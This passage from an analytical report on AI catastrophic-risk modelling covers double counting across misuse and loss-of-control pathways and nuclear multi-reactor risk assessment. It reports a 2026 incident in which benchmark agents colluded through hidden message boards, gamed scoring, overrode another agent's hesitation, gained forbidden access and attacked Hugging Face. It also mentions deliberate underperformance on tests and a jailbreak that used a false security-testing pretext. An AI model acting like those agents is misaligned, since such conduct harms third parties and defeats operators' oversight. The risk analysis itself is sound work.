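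Murray and colleagues note that SaferAI's models do not measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, even though more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed. A combined curve made from such models could therefore be too low even if the analyst adds the pathways correctly.

The gates also leave out a leak term, the small probability that an attack succeeds in a way nobody has modelled. With a 5% leak, the OR gate in the table would give 71.5% instead of 70%. A leak matters far more for rare disasters. If the known routes add up to a 1 in 10,000 chance, a leak of 1 in 1,000 would make the true chance about 11 times as high. But there is no obvious way to estimate the leak, and a guess could easily determine the whole result.

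The model also omits how much damage varies between attacks, because the experts' ranges describe only their uncertainty about the average. Murray and colleagues say that this probably makes the total too low if a few attacks are vastly more damaging than the rest, and they recommend modelling such tail risks separately. The omission seriously limits the model's use for a frequency-severity curve, because regulators care most about the tail.

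All the models also assume that tests measure an AI system's abilities correctly. Tests may miss abilities because testers do not try hard enough to elicit them or because the system deliberately underperforms. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests have missed dangerous abilities, in which case every pathway is ten times as frequent as estimated. The expected frequencies are then 2.8 times the original estimates (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10).

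If three teams treated their errors as independent, they would put the chance that all of them were this wrong at 0.8%. If they rely on the same tests, the chance is 20%. Murray and colleagues expect that this shared uncertainty would matter more than any other parameter if their models included it.

Loss of control adds a further difficulty because it has no baseline without AI. SaferAI has begun to apply its method to CBRN risks, but its researchers say they are taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control. An analyst who built a combined curve from their work would have numbers for cyber misuse and perhaps later for biological misuse, but none for loss of control, which drove the tail in the worked example.

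### Expected harm as a basis for thresholds

Anterola and colleagues use SaferAI's method in their work on common thresholds. For each of ten cyber pathways, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then add the results. For phishing without AI, they assume 80 million attempts per year with a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, or $80 billion per year. They assume that an AI model with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add 16 million attempts per year with a 12% success rate if it were open to the public. This would add $19.2 billion of damage per year.

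They chose illustrative numbers for each of the ten pathways so that the baseline total would match the outside estimate of $500 billion per year, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

An analyst can still turn the model into a frequency-severity curve by keeping the frequency of successful attacks separate from the damage each one causes. The upper part of the curve looks like this:

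| Damage per attack | Successful attacks per year without AI | Attacks per year added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least $4 million | 38,000 | 4,500 |
| At least $50 million | 580 | 1.6 |
| At least $500 million | 77 | 0.35 |
| At least $3 billion | 7.2 | 0.0026 |
| At least $10 billion | 1.2 | 0.00024 |

Fitting pathway estimates to a known total can hide errors, because an overestimate in one pathway can offset an underestimate in another. The middle column, for example, implies about seven cyberattacks per year that each cost at least $3 billion, even without AI, which seems far too many.

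The last column falls steeply because of a few assumptions about the most sophisticated attacks. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Anterola and colleagues assume that only 0.2% of the attempts that AI adds succeed, compared with 10% of other attempts. They point out that setting AI's effect on the most sophisticated attacks to zero would hardly change their total of $67.9 billion in added harm. But that would remove every added attack that costs $50 million or more.

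If the added attempts against infrastructure instead succeeded 10% of the time, total expected harm would rise by only 0.5%, but AI would add attacks of at least $3 billion about 45 times as often. The assumed success rate therefore matters little for estimating average harm, but it is one of the most important numbers in the model for estimating the tail.

How analysts divide an attack into steps can matter just as much. To estimate how often AI-assisted attacks take over a company's network, Anterola and colleagues use a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 out of 10 attempts. They also multiply separate estimates for each phase of an attack, which gives a success rate of 8.4%. Using the lower rate for both company-network pathways would cut total added harm from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. The researchers do not resolve the disagreement, and neither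 figure is clearly better, because the test did not involve a real company with active defenders and the phase estimates come from a different kind of attack.

Their main proposed threshold would require stronger safeguards for any model that, using a fixed amount of computing, can complete the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. This threshold does not depend on the dollar total. They use the dollar model to estimate how tightly a company would have to restrict access. To keep the added harm below $1 billion per year, the company would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access.

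For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues set up the same formula with casualties instead of dollars but do not put numbers in it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no useful record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill, so nobody can check a model against past attacks.

The researchers divide an attack into six stages, all of which must succeed, although some can succeed in several ways. AI has so far helped most with the stages that depend on information. Suppose planning succeeds half the time, and the chance of completing everything else is 1 in 1,000. If AI made planning certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Help with the physical stages could raise it far more. They warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already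 making those stages easier.

In Anthropic's trials, people with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on planning a biological attack as people without it, and with Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Assessors then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues say the decline could be noise or could be due to the model recognising the test. They conclude that no existing biological test is good enough to support a numerical threshold. Even a reliable ratio would not give a frequency, because doubling the chance of success adds far more successful attacks if there is one attempt per year than if there is one per century.

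Anterola and colleagues would set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that progress at Anthropic between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times faster than the trend, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

Even with a perfect exchange rate between dollars and lives, these outputs could not form a combined curve, because the cyber total has already merged frequent small losses with rare large ones and the biological model has no total. The speed of AI research is a shared cause, or a common parent in a Bayesian network, so it should not be added to the sum. If faster progress doubled the frequency of biological and cyber disasters, an analyst should double the frequencies on those two curves rather than add a third curve.

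Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem within their cyber model. Criminals can use stolen passwords to launch ransomware attacks, for example, but the model treats the two as separate pathways and adds them. They recommend replacing the sum with an attack tree that accounts for how one attack leads to another.

### A report card based on the worst scenario

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) takes a broader but less precise approach. Assessors use its workbook to examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world, and possible effects on society. For each of these, they write scenarios, break them into steps, and then assign each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels.

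Most likelihood levels cover a tenfold range, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 over the assessment period. The severity levels include deaths, economic damage and effects that are harder to measure, such as the breakdown of governments.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Implied damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
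| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

This puts unlike harms on one scale, but the exchange rate between dollars and deaths changes from level to level. A cyberattack that kills nobody and costs $50 billion reaches level 4, alongside a pandemic that kills 40,000 people. At the rate implied by most other levels, the cyberattack would count as 5,000 deaths and belong in level 3. The top levels are also very wide. Level 5 runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, so it hides most of the differences that an F-N curve would show in the tail.

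The workbook converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects, and the highest overall. If team members still disagree after discussing a scenario, they use the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk.

Taking the maximum prevents double counting. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that assessors miss fewer risks. Assessors might think of an escaped AI system attacking a power grid when they consider the system's planning ability, its knowledge of computer security, its internet access and the infrastructure at risk. They could then enter the same scenario four times without changing the maximum.

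The same rule prevents the report card from showing how risks add up. Suppose three scenarios, one for each pathway, would each kill about 10,000 people, with yearly probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0004. All three fall in the likelihood level from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one happens is about 0.0012, which belongs in the next level up, but the report card would show the same maximum for one such scenario, all three or a hundred.

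The workbook also produces a second table that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, which an analyst could use to build a rough total. For example, three scenarios that each have a probability between about 0.0001 and 0.001 would have a combined probability between about 0.0003 and 0.003. But if assessors had entered one scenario three times, the analyst would count it three times. The workbook would need a common label for repeated scenarios before anyone could safely add them.

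The workbook's method for finding scenarios may be more useful for a combined curve than its scoring. In more detailed assessments, assessors consider how each aspect of an AI system could interact with the others and record any new danger as a separate scenario. This could reveal combinations of misuse and loss of control that separate teams would miss.

Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that a single measure of risk hides how risks differ and interact. They therefore let users group the results by type of harm to society, such as infrastructure failure or a breakdown of public health. The grouped results again show where the worst scenarios lie, but they don't give the probability that one of them will happen.

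### Whether to put numbers on AI risk now

The main argument for using numbers is that they make mistakes easier to find. If a company predicts a "significant" increase in cybercrime, almost any outcome could seem to confirm it. If it predicts ten times as much damage and the damage hardly changes, it has a reason to revise its model. Murray and colleagues add that published estimates let experts identify exactly where they disagree. In related work, Chloé Touzet and others at SaferAI reviewed five safety-critical fields and recommended a similar structured approach for AI.

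Nuclear safety offers some evidence that a risk model can help show where the danger lies even when its numbers are unreliable. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. The study drew strong criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But WASH-1400 had also concluded that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators had concentrated on. Minor faults of this kind led to the accident at Three Mile Island later in 1979.

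The comparison has limits. Nuclear analysts could divide a reactor into parts, such as pumps and valves, and study how each could fail. As Wisakanto and colleagues explain, nobody can yet divide an AI system this way, and it may find ways to cause harm that its designers never considered. Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. If AI made ransomware more profitable, more criminals would take it up and companies would spend more on security. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and do not link the number of attacks to how profitable they are.

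Some of these effects might be easier to capture by asking experts directly how much damage they expect from an AI model. The experts could account for all the effects together without specifying each connection. They might also agree on many narrow questions but disagree about the total, and a detailed model would hide that disagreement in its structure.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that experts who answer a broad one may be imagining quite different scenarios. A detailed model also shows which step contributes most to the risk, unlike a single total. But the researchers are not sure whether these advantages outweigh the errors from combining the answers. They would like to collect direct estimates of the total risk as well and use them to find where their models are unrealistic, but they have not yet had the time or money.

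## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the problem of double counting

Every attack in SaferAI's models starts with a person who wants to cause harm. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's computer systems without anyone telling them to. Nobody died, so the break-in does not appear on an F-N curve. If a similar event killed people, analysts could easily put it on both the cyber and loss-of-control curves, or leave it off all of them.

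### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It gave a benchmark called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working through a task over many steps. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public, to see what the models could do.

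Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

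OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data before losing access on July 13. On July 19, the day an alert finally led OpenAI to investigate, agents also gained full control of one of its own research clusters.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from this group. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions as a motive. OpenAI's version of the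 scoring program did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

In both accounts, nobody ordered the attack. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" about AI agents that can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

### Which curve the break-in belongs on

A group of AI agents, acting against their operators' intentions, caused the harm through a cyberattack. A cyber team collecting every serious intrusion by AI would include the break-in, and so would a team collecting cases of AI systems escaping their limits.

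Cyber misuse requires a person who intends harm, so the break-in fits loss of control better. This is debatable, because loss of control also means that the operators cannot readily stop the system. OpenAI could stop the tests once it understood what was happening, and it began to do so on July 19, but by then the agents had been communicating for 11 days and Hugging Face had already dealt with the intrusion. Operators can hardly stop something they have not noticed, so it seems reasonable to count the break-in as a small loss of control. OpenAI says only that its models now "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

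The cause was also unclear at first. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which AI model was behind it. OpenAI did not say that the agents were its own until July 21. Before then, an analyst would probably have recorded the intrusion as an ordinary cyberattack by an unknown criminal.

Public databases can easily record one event as several. The AI Incident Database lists the break-in once, as *Incident 1604*, and groups 12 reports under it. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses software to collect and label news, created at least seven entries for the break-in. The first, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated July 20, and the last, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), is dated August 6.

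The entries also label the cause differently. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists it as a malfunction, while *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) lists it as "malfunction and misuse". The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views. An analyst who used them to estimate how often AI agents break into companies would count this attack seven times, and might classify some of those counts as misuse.

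The AI Incident Database avoids double counting by grouping cases that have the same causes, harms and AI system. Applying this rule still takes judgement. Another entry in the database covers 53 instances in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted users' images to outside websites, and a different database might record these as 53 incidents.

AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 lists three kinds of conduct, and an incident qualifies if the model does "any of" them. The break-in resembles two, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, although it did far too little damage to meet the law's threshold. A regulator who only has to decide whether an incident qualifies doesn't have to choose between them. But a regulator who estimated a frequency for each kind of conduct and added them would have to correct for the overlap, or incidents that fit two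 kinds would be counted twice.

### An attack that people directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that looks similar but belongs on a different curve. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

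The AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. They chose the targets and approved the start of each attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The hackers had told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company test its defences.

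AI did most of the hacking in both attacks, so its share of the work cannot determine which pathway each attack belongs to. The attacks differ in who set the goal. The Chinese group wanted to steal data and used Claude to do it, which makes its campaign cyber misuse.

The two attacks had similar approval steps. In the espionage campaign, a person gave permission. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused because it recognised that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

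The distinction would hold even if people made fewer decisions. A hacker who names a target and leaves everything else to an AI system is still misusing it. The case becomes hard to classify only when the system attacks targets the hacker did not choose.

### Scenarios that mix the pathways

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misuse and misalignment as separate mechanisms that can occur together, and describes its pathways as "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent". Four kinds of mixed scenario complicate a combined curve, and they do not all need the same correction.

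In the simplest kind of overlap, a misaligned AI system kills people with a pathogen or a cyberattack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* contains an example of this overlap between categories that look separate. It classifies biological and cyber risks as intentional, and treats the AI itself as the actor in a sudden loss of control. But its example of a sudden loss of control is an AI system that creates biological weapons and builds drones. The paper assigns no probabilities, so it doesn't count anything twice, but if two teams used its categories to estimate the frequencies of engineered pandemics and AI takeovers separately, both could include this scenario.

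A person might also deliberately release an AI system that nobody can control. Suppose an extremist tells an agent to shut down the hospitals in one city, and the agent copies itself and shuts down hospitals in ten countries. The extremist intended some of the deaths but perhaps not most of them. An extremist who wanted as many deaths as possible would have intended all of them, even though nobody could stop the agent.

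A third kind of scenario starts with the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If hackers stole the weights and a terrorist used them to help make a pathogen, the theft would be a cyberattack, but the deaths would come from biological misuse. Only the pandemic belongs on an F-N curve, because the theft itself kills nobody. Preventing the theft would still count as a cybersecurity measure. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that SB 53 requires safety frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights. Much of the benefit from such measures might appear on the biological curve.

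Finally, one failed safeguard can lead to harm through two pathways. Suppose a single monitoring system checks for both dangerous requests and dangerous behaviour by the model, and it fails. A terrorist gets the model's help with a pathogen, and six months later the model escapes and attacks a power grid. These are separate events despite their shared cause, so both belong in the total. Subtracting one of them would make the total too low.

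Sienicki and Sienicki represent this kind of connection in their framework, which gives each pathway a score based on several factors. The scores for misuse and for autonomous misalignment both depend on the AI system's capability, its access to the outside world and the weakness of its safeguards, so better safeguards would lower both. The framework has no numbers, and they do not try to combine the scores, which they say would require accounting explicitly for overlap and dependence.

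### Three rules for assigning events

An analyst could assign each event to a pathway by asking who intended the harm, what means caused it, or which safeguard failed first.

| Event | By who intended the harm | By means of harm | By first safeguard to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Cyber misuse | Cyber | Cyber misuse |
| Hugging Face break-in of 2026 | Loss of control | Cyber | Unclear |
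| Misaligned system releases a pathogen | Loss of control | Biological | Loss of control |
| Person releases a system that exceeds its orders | Unclear | Whatever means it used | Misuse |
| Terrorist makes a pathogen with a stolen model | Biological misuse | Biological | Cyber |

The first rule fits the definitions of misuse and loss of control and gives a clear answer for most events, but it handles the extremist's attack on hospitals poorly. One solution is to ask whether the person intended harm on the scale that occurred. But then an attack meant to kill 100 people would count as misuse if it killed 100 and as loss of control if it killed a million. Many of the worst cases of misuse would move to the loss-of-control curve, which would make misuse look less dangerous in the tail. The alternative is to treat the whole event as misuse if anyone intended to kill. This is easier to apply,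 but it hides that most of the deaths happened because nobody could stop the system.

The rule also has no category for honest mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses a training exercise in which Anthropic's Claude attacked real computer systems. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, so it treated the systems it found as part of the exercise. The institute lists this as a sign of loss of control, partly because Claude had noted a problem while reasoning and continued anyway. Someone else might blame the people who wrote the instructions. The intent rule assigns the case to loss of control mainly because nobody meant to cause harm.

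The means of harm is usually the easiest thing to establish. Hugging Face knew that it had suffered a cyberattack well before anyone knew who was responsible. Classifying events by means of harm also suits hospitals and public health agencies, which have to respond to a pandemic in much the same way whoever started it. But it handles loss of control badly, because loss of control has no means of its own. If every loss of control that killed at least a million people did so through a pathogen or a cyberattack, all of those events would be counted as biological or cyber, and loss of control's share of the tail would fall to zero even though the danger had not changed. A regulator who saw those shares might conclude that misaligned AI was not worth worrying about.

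Assigning events by the first failed safeguard would help a company decide what to fix. The pandemic caused by a stolen model would be counted under the cyber pathway, because better security could have prevented it. This would surprise anyone who expected a cyber curve to show only deaths from cyberattacks.

It can also be hard to say which failure came first. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the cheating that later contributed to the break-in. It had also left out protections that it uses for the public, and its monitoring system was not running on these tests. The company later calculated that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to isolate them. An analyst who starts with the training would choose loss of control,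 while one who starts with the software flaws would choose cyber. In other scenarios, no safeguard fails, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights and a terrorist downloads and uses them.

Intent is probably the best basis for a combined curve because it keeps loss of control separate without changing the definitions. The analyst can still label each scenario with the means and the failed safeguards, and regroup the results later. Banks also use fixed rules to assign each loss with mixed causes to a single category.

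Having every team use the same rule matters more than which rule they choose. Suppose the biological team assigns events by means and the loss-of-control team assigns them by intent. If a misaligned system releases a pathogen, both teams will count the event. If the teams swap rules, neither will count it. The combined curve would be wrong in both cases, even though each team is following a sensible rule.

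### Correcting the total

At a million deaths, the invented example has yearly frequencies of 0.0001 for biological misuse, 0.000001 for cyber misuse and 0.0002 for loss of control, or 0.000301 in total. Suppose the biological and loss-of-control teams both counted disasters in which a misaligned system releases a pathogen, and these have a yearly frequency of 0.00005. Counting them only once gives the correct total of 0.000251, or about one disaster every 4,000 years instead of one every 3,300.

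The analyst still has to decide where the overlap belongs:

| Treatment of the overlap | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Mixed | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted twice | 33% | 0.3% | 66% | – | 0.000301 |
| Assigned to biological misuse | 40% | 0.4% | 60% | – | 0.000251 |
| Assigned to loss of control | 20% | 0.4% | 80% | – | 0.000251 |
| Shown separately | 20% | 0.4% | 60% | 20% | 0.000251 |

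Moving the overlap from the biological pathway to the other cuts the biological share from about 40% to 20% without changing the total. Two analysts who agree about every scenario could therefore disagree about how much of the tail comes from biology. Showing the overlap separately makes it clear why they disagree.

It also helps with decisions about safeguards. Pathogens cause 40% of the disasters in this part of the tail, whether or not a person intended to release them. If checking orders for synthetic DNA prevented half of these pathogen disasters, it would cut the total by 20%. An analyst who had assigned the overlap to loss of control, and looked only at the biological curve, would estimate the reduction at 10%.

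Similarly, 80% of the disasters involve loss of control. The two figures add up to more than 100% because both include the disasters in the overlap. Counting these twice is correct here, since either kind of safeguard could prevent them.

When any two pathways can overlap, and some events fit all three, the analyst needs a formula called inclusion-exclusion. If B, C and L are the lists of events for biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control, and F is the yearly frequency of events on a list that kill at least N people, then

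F(total) = F(B) + F(C) + F(L) − F(B and C) − F(B and L) − F(C and L) + F(B and C and L).

The last term corrects for events on all three lists, such as a misaligned system hacking into a laboratory and using its equipment to make a pathogen. The first three terms count this event three times and the next three subtract it three times, so the last term adds it back once.

At 10,000 deaths, the three pathways in the invented example add up to 0.0012 per year. Suppose cyber misuse and loss of control overlap by 0.0002, biological misuse and loss of control by 0.0001, and biological and cyber misuse by 0.00005. Each of these figures includes events with a frequency of 0.00003 that appear on all three lists. The correct total is

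0.0012 − 0.0002 − 0.0001 − 0.00005 + 0.00003 = 0.00088.

This is below the regulator's limit of 0.001.

The formula doesn't assume that the pathways are independent, but an analyst can easily make that assumption by mistake. The overlap between biological misuse and loss of control at a million deaths is the frequency of single disasters that appear on both lists. An analyst who multiplies the two pathways' frequencies, 0.0001 and 0.0002, gets about 0.00000002, which is roughly the chance that two separate disasters, one from each pathway, happen in the same year. In this example, the overlap is 2,500 times as large.

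An analyst can't find the overlap from the three curves alone. They need the scenarios behind the curves, with a common label for any scenario that appears more than once. If two teams give different frequencies for the same scenario, they have to agree on one estimate before the analyst can remove the duplicate. The number of overlap terms at each severity also grows quickly, from four for three pathways to 11 for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. It is usually easier to sort the scenarios into categories that don't overlap, including mixed categories, before anyone estimates a frequency.

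An analyst who cannot determine the size of the overlap can still put limits on the total. It cannot be higher than the sum of the curves or lower than the highest curve. At a million deaths, it must lie between 0.0002 and 0.000301, so double counting could make the sum at most about 50% too high. With three pathways, the sum cannot be more than three times the correct total, because no event can be counted more than three times. Even a threefold error is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of AI risk.

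### Scenarios that every team leaves out

The opposite error happens when each team leaves a mixed scenario for another team to count. If the biological and loss-of-control teams both left out misaligned systems that release pathogens, their curves at a million deaths would fall to 0.00005 and 0.00015, respectively. Adding cyber misuse would bring the total to 0.000201, which is 20% too low.

Both teams could have good reasons. The biological team might study only people who want to cause harm. Anthropic's planning trials, for instance, do not directly measure what an AI system could do without a person. The loss-of-control team might focus on whether an AI system would turn against its operators and leave the details of a pathogen to biologists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that discussions of sudden loss of control tend to pay less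 attention to concrete scenarios. A team that never specifies how people would die may not notice that a scenario is missing.

Something similar may have happened inside OpenAI before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and gain forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a software service, and the security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

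The security team had treated the problem as a fault in a computer system, while the earlier observation concerned the agents' behavior. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it passed on warnings contributed to the incident, although it does not say that each team expected another to act. A simpler explanation is also possible, since the AI Incident Database lists a New York Times report that executives ignored two employees who had warned months earlier that the company was not doing enough about security.

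Teams can also miss harm that arises only when pathways interact. If a cyberattack shut down hospitals during a pandemic, more people would die of the disease than the biological team had estimated. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that analysts have to assess such losses together, because one disaster can change how much harm another does.

Missing scenarios are more dangerous than duplicates because the error they cause has no similar limit and can't be detected from the three curves. Anyone who compares the teams' lists can find the duplicates. It is therefore safer to let each team include every mixed scenario it can think of, and then have one person remove the duplicates, than to give the teams strict boundaries at the start.

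## Nuclear sites with several reactors

Nuclear analysts face a similar problem at sites with more than one reactor. If a large earthquake could damage two reactors, each reactor's risk assessment includes it. Adding the two assessments counts the earthquake as two accidents, when it would cause one accident about twice as bad.

### Why analysts studied one reactor at a time

Analysts assess a reactor by listing the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut, and working out which further failures would let the core overheat and be damaged. They have usually done this for a single reactor, even at sites with several.

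One likely reason is that American rules discourage reactors from sharing safety equipment. Stutzke (2014), in *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Accident Risk*, explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows sharing only if it would not significantly impair safety, including the ability to shut down the other reactors safely after an accident at one. Another likely reason is that a model of one reactor is already large, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each extra reactor. A 1983 study of the Seabrook plant did consider accidents at two reactors, but the owners never built the second. The NRC's major 1990 study left such accidents out.

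The disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 drew attention to the gap. An earthquake and tsunami struck the whole site, and three reactors suffered core damage. Before the second and third cores were damaged, a hydrogen explosion affected facilities that the reactors shared. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes the disaster as one of the most complete examples of failure through interdependence that risk planners had not modelled accurately. In September 2011, the NRC's commissioners directed their staff to study the risk from an entire site.

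### What two reactors share

*NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) presents the results for two nearly identical reactors at an unnamed American plant, as it was in 2012. The team looked for dependencies in three phases, using a checklist based on work by the IAEA and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body.

The first phase covered events that could start an accident at both reactors. An event qualified if it would shut down both at once, shut down one and impair the other, or impair both so badly that they would eventually have to shut down. Qualifying events included earthquakes, strong winds, some fires, and the loss of outside power or cooling water. A burst tube in one reactor's steam generator did not qualify.

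Events on this list do not always affect both reactors. The full draft report *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) uses American records to estimate how often a power loss affects both. It estimates that this happens in 62.5% of losses caused by bad weather, 50% of those caused by grid failure, and only 5.6% of those caused by a fault inside the plant.

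In the second phase, the team looked for shared resources and connected equipment and found few, mainly electrical switchyards, a backup power source, emergency water, portable pumps and some connected buildings. These matter most when both reactors need them at once. For example, spraying water inside the containment, the strong building around a reactor, is an emergency measure that needs both of the site's fire-water tanks. Analysts who assess each reactor separately could assume that the spray works at each, but it cannot work at both in the same accident.

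The third phase covered identical components, equipment that is close together, people and organisations, accidents that spread, and parts that the same earthquake would break in both reactors. Identical pumps can fail for the same reason, such as a design fault. The two crews have the same training and procedures, which could lead them to make the same mistake, though analysts generally believe common training does more good than harm.

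Cooper and colleagues distinguish these common causes from cascades, in which a failure at one reactor leads to a failure at the other. Their core-damage estimates include cascades only for certain fires. They also simulated hydrogen leaking from a damaged reactor into a building the reactors share. Without ventilation, the gas ignited with enough force to wreck the building, and they could not rule out that this would disable the second reactor. They left such cascades out of the total but judged that these were probably not a major contributor, because few accidents would breach the containment early enough.

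### How often both reactors fail

The NRC team illustrates the problem with a Venn diagram of two overlapping circles. Each circle contains every accident that damages one reactor's core, and the overlap contains the accidents that damage both. As with overlapping AI pathways, the frequency of damage to at least one reactor is the sum of the circles minus the overlap. To find the size of the overlap, the team went through the combinations of failures that could damage the first reactor and estimated how often each would also damage the second:

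F(both) = F(first) × s × (c + p − cp).

Here s is the share of starting events that affect both reactors. The coupling factor, c, is the chance that the second reactor suffers the same failure for the same reason, and p is the chance that it suffers core damage through unrelated failures. Subtracting cp avoids double counting the cases where both happen.

Suppose a combination of failures damages the first reactor once in a million years, and the starting event always affects both reactors. The second reactor has a 0.0001 chance of failing independently, and the coupling factor is 0.2. Its chance of failing is then 0.2 + 0.0001 − 0.00002, or 0.20008, so both reactors fail about twice in 10 million years. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10 billion years. The coupling makes the joint accident about 2,000 times as frequent.

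In this example, the result depends almost entirely on the coupling factor. Doubling that factor would double the result, while doubling the chance of an independent failure would raise it by only 0.04%.

The NRC team used a coupling factor of 0.2 for most failures of identical components. They used 1.0 for very large groups, such as the six cooling-water pumps at each reactor, because anything that disabled all six at one reactor would probably disable all six at the other. They also used 1.0 for efforts to restore outside power. Records contain too few failures of this kind to support precise figures, so the team deliberately chose high ones.

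A coupling factor applies only to the failures that the reactors have in common. In one combination, the emergency generators fail and the operators then fail to restore power. The generators have a coupling factor of 0.2, but the second crew makes its mistake independently, with a probability of 0.057. The chance of both failures at the second reactor is about 0.011. Leaving out the second crew's probability would make the result about 17 times too high. But when the team corrected for details like this across all weather-related power losses, the estimate fell by only 3%.

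### Which causes damage both reactors

The table uses the figures in the draft report by Cooper and colleagues. Frequencies are per million years of reactor operation.

| Cause | Damage to the first reactor | Damage to both | Share of first-reactor damage | Share of damage to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 52 | 0.3 | 42% | 2% |
| Loss of outside power | 40 | 1.8 | 32% | 14% |
| Strong winds | 14 | 0.8 | 11% | 6% |
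| Earthquakes | 11 | 6.9 | 9% | 53% |
| Loss of cooling water | 9 | 3.2 | 7% | 25% |
| Total | 125 | 13 | 100% | 100% |

Fires are the largest cause of damage to a single reactor but almost never damage both reactors. Earthquakes cause less of the single-reactor damage but are the main cause of damage to both. This real risk assessment shows the same pattern as the invented AI example, in which cyber misuse caused most of the smaller disasters and almost none of the largest. A plant owner who studied only one reactor would have good reason to concentrate on fires and could miss the main cause of the worst accidents.

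The strength of the earthquake matters too. Of the earthquakes that damage the first reactor, only 6% also damage the second in the weakest class that the team modelled, but practically all do in the strongest classes.

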